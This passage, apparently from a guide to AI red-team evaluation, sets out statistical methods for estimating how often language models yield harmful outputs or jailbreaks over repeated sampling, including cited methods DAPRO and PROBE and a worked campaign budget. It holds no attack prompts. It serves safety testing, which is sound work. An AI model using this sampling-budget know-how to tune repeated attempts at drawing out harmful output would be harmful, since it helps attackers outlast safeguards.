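A team can let the sampling limit depend on the responses if it decides at random whether to continue, with a known, non-zero probability of continuing that is based only on what has happened so far. The analyst then computes the weights turn by turn, as for refusals, but uses the known probabilities instead of estimating them.

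*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, May 2026) presents DAPRO, which allocates the budget dynamically in this multi-turn setting. An adaptive rule can save many turns when early responses predict harm well, but it makes record-keeping more important because the analyst needs the continuation probability from every turn. The recorded probabilities will be wrong if a tester overrides the random decision to continue or stop.

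A team can also adapt between prompts. Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, process tasks one at a time and update their bounds after each. They bound the time to success from above, to tell a user how many steps an agent may need, but they note that the event could also be unsafe behaviour. Their method, PROBE, runs each task to its bound with a known probability π. If the agent runs and fails to finish in time, the error counts as 1/π, and otherwise as zero. The simplest update is

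new τ = old τ + η × (α − weighted error),

where η is a small step size and a lower τ gives longer bounds. PROBE refines this by adding the predicted error for tasks it skips and subtracting a matching amount for tasks it runs, which leaves the average unchanged.

In tests on software engineering and information retrieval, the simple update gave bounds that were too long, while PROBE gave shorter bounds with coverage closer to the 90% target. The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With 1,000 tasks, the allowance for chance alone lowers the guaranteed coverage by nearly 8 percentage points at 95% confidence, even if every task runs to its bound. Maor Lotan and colleagues also assume that the success checker is reliable, so labels still need to be checked.

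### Planning the next campaign

More prompts, more draws per prompt and more human checks reduce different errors. A small pilot can show which error is largest.

If false flags are common, human checks take priority over drawing more samples, which can't help because each additional sample could also be falsely flagged.

More prompts help when risk varies widely between them. With n prompts and k draws from each, the variance of the estimated mean rate is

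V/n + W/(nk),

where V is the variance of p between prompts and W is the average of p(1 − p). Extra draws per prompt shrink only the second term. If preparing a new prompt costs as much as a draws, the most efficient number of draws per prompt is

k = √(a × W/V).

In the earlier mixture, where 10% of prompts carry a 10% risk and the rest almost none, W is about ten times V. The best choice is then about 32 draws per prompt if adding a prompt takes as many resources as 100 draws, and one draw per prompt if adding a prompt takes no extra resources.

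Drawing more samples per prompt is worthwhile when the decision concerns a persistent attacker who could make more tries than the test does, or when predictive bounds keep hitting their cap. If the attacker could make far more tries than the test, extrapolation or importance sampling may take less compute.

Suppose a team has 200,000 draws and 25 hours of expert time, enough to check 1,500 outputs at one a minute. It wants to know what share of prompts produce a harmful output within 100 draws.

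The team starts with a pilot of 200 prompts with 50 draws each. The judge flags 60 of the 10,000 outputs. Experts check all 60 and find 24 real harms, which come from six prompts. The other 36 flags are false, or about 0.36% of all draws.

At that rate, if the false flags are spread evenly, about 30% of prompts will have at least one within 100 draws. If the true share of prompts that yield harm is 4%, the estimate from unchecked flags will be about 33%. The team therefore reserves enough expert time to check every flag in the main campaign.

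It has 190,000 draws left and could divide them in several ways. The margins below assume that 4% of prompts produce a harmful output within 100 draws.

| Prompts × draws each | What the team learns |
|---|---|
| 190 × 1,000 | Share within 100 draws, give or take 2.8 points, and the curve up to draw 1,000 |
| 1,900 × 100 | Share within 100 draws, give or take 0.9 points |
| 19,000 × 10 | A precise share within 10 draws, but only an extrapolation to 100 |

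The team picks 1,900 different prompts and samples each one 100 times, because this answers its question most precisely. It takes all 100 samples even if the judge flags an early one, so a false alarm can't cut a run short. The judge will probably flag about 1,140 outputs. Checking them would take 19 hours and leave time for 300 more checks.

The team uses those 300 checks on unflagged outputs with high judge scores to look for kinds of harm that the judge misses, but that is far too few to rule out such harms.

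Different pilot results would have changed the plan. If nearly every flag had been correct, the team could have checked only a sample and spent more on prompts. If first harms had appeared on many prompts and mostly near draw 50, the risk would probably have been widespread but low on each draw, and longer runs would have been more useful.

The main campaign also gives a simple predictive bound. If 76 of the 1,900 prompts (4%) yield harm, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share is about 4.8%. The team can then give every new prompt from the same source a lower bound of 100 draws, with coverage of at least 95%. This requires no prediction model or weights, because every prompt had the same sampling limit. Separate bounds for each prompt are worth the extra work only if the product will treat prompts differently and the team has the resources to train and calibrate a model on many thousands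 of prompts.
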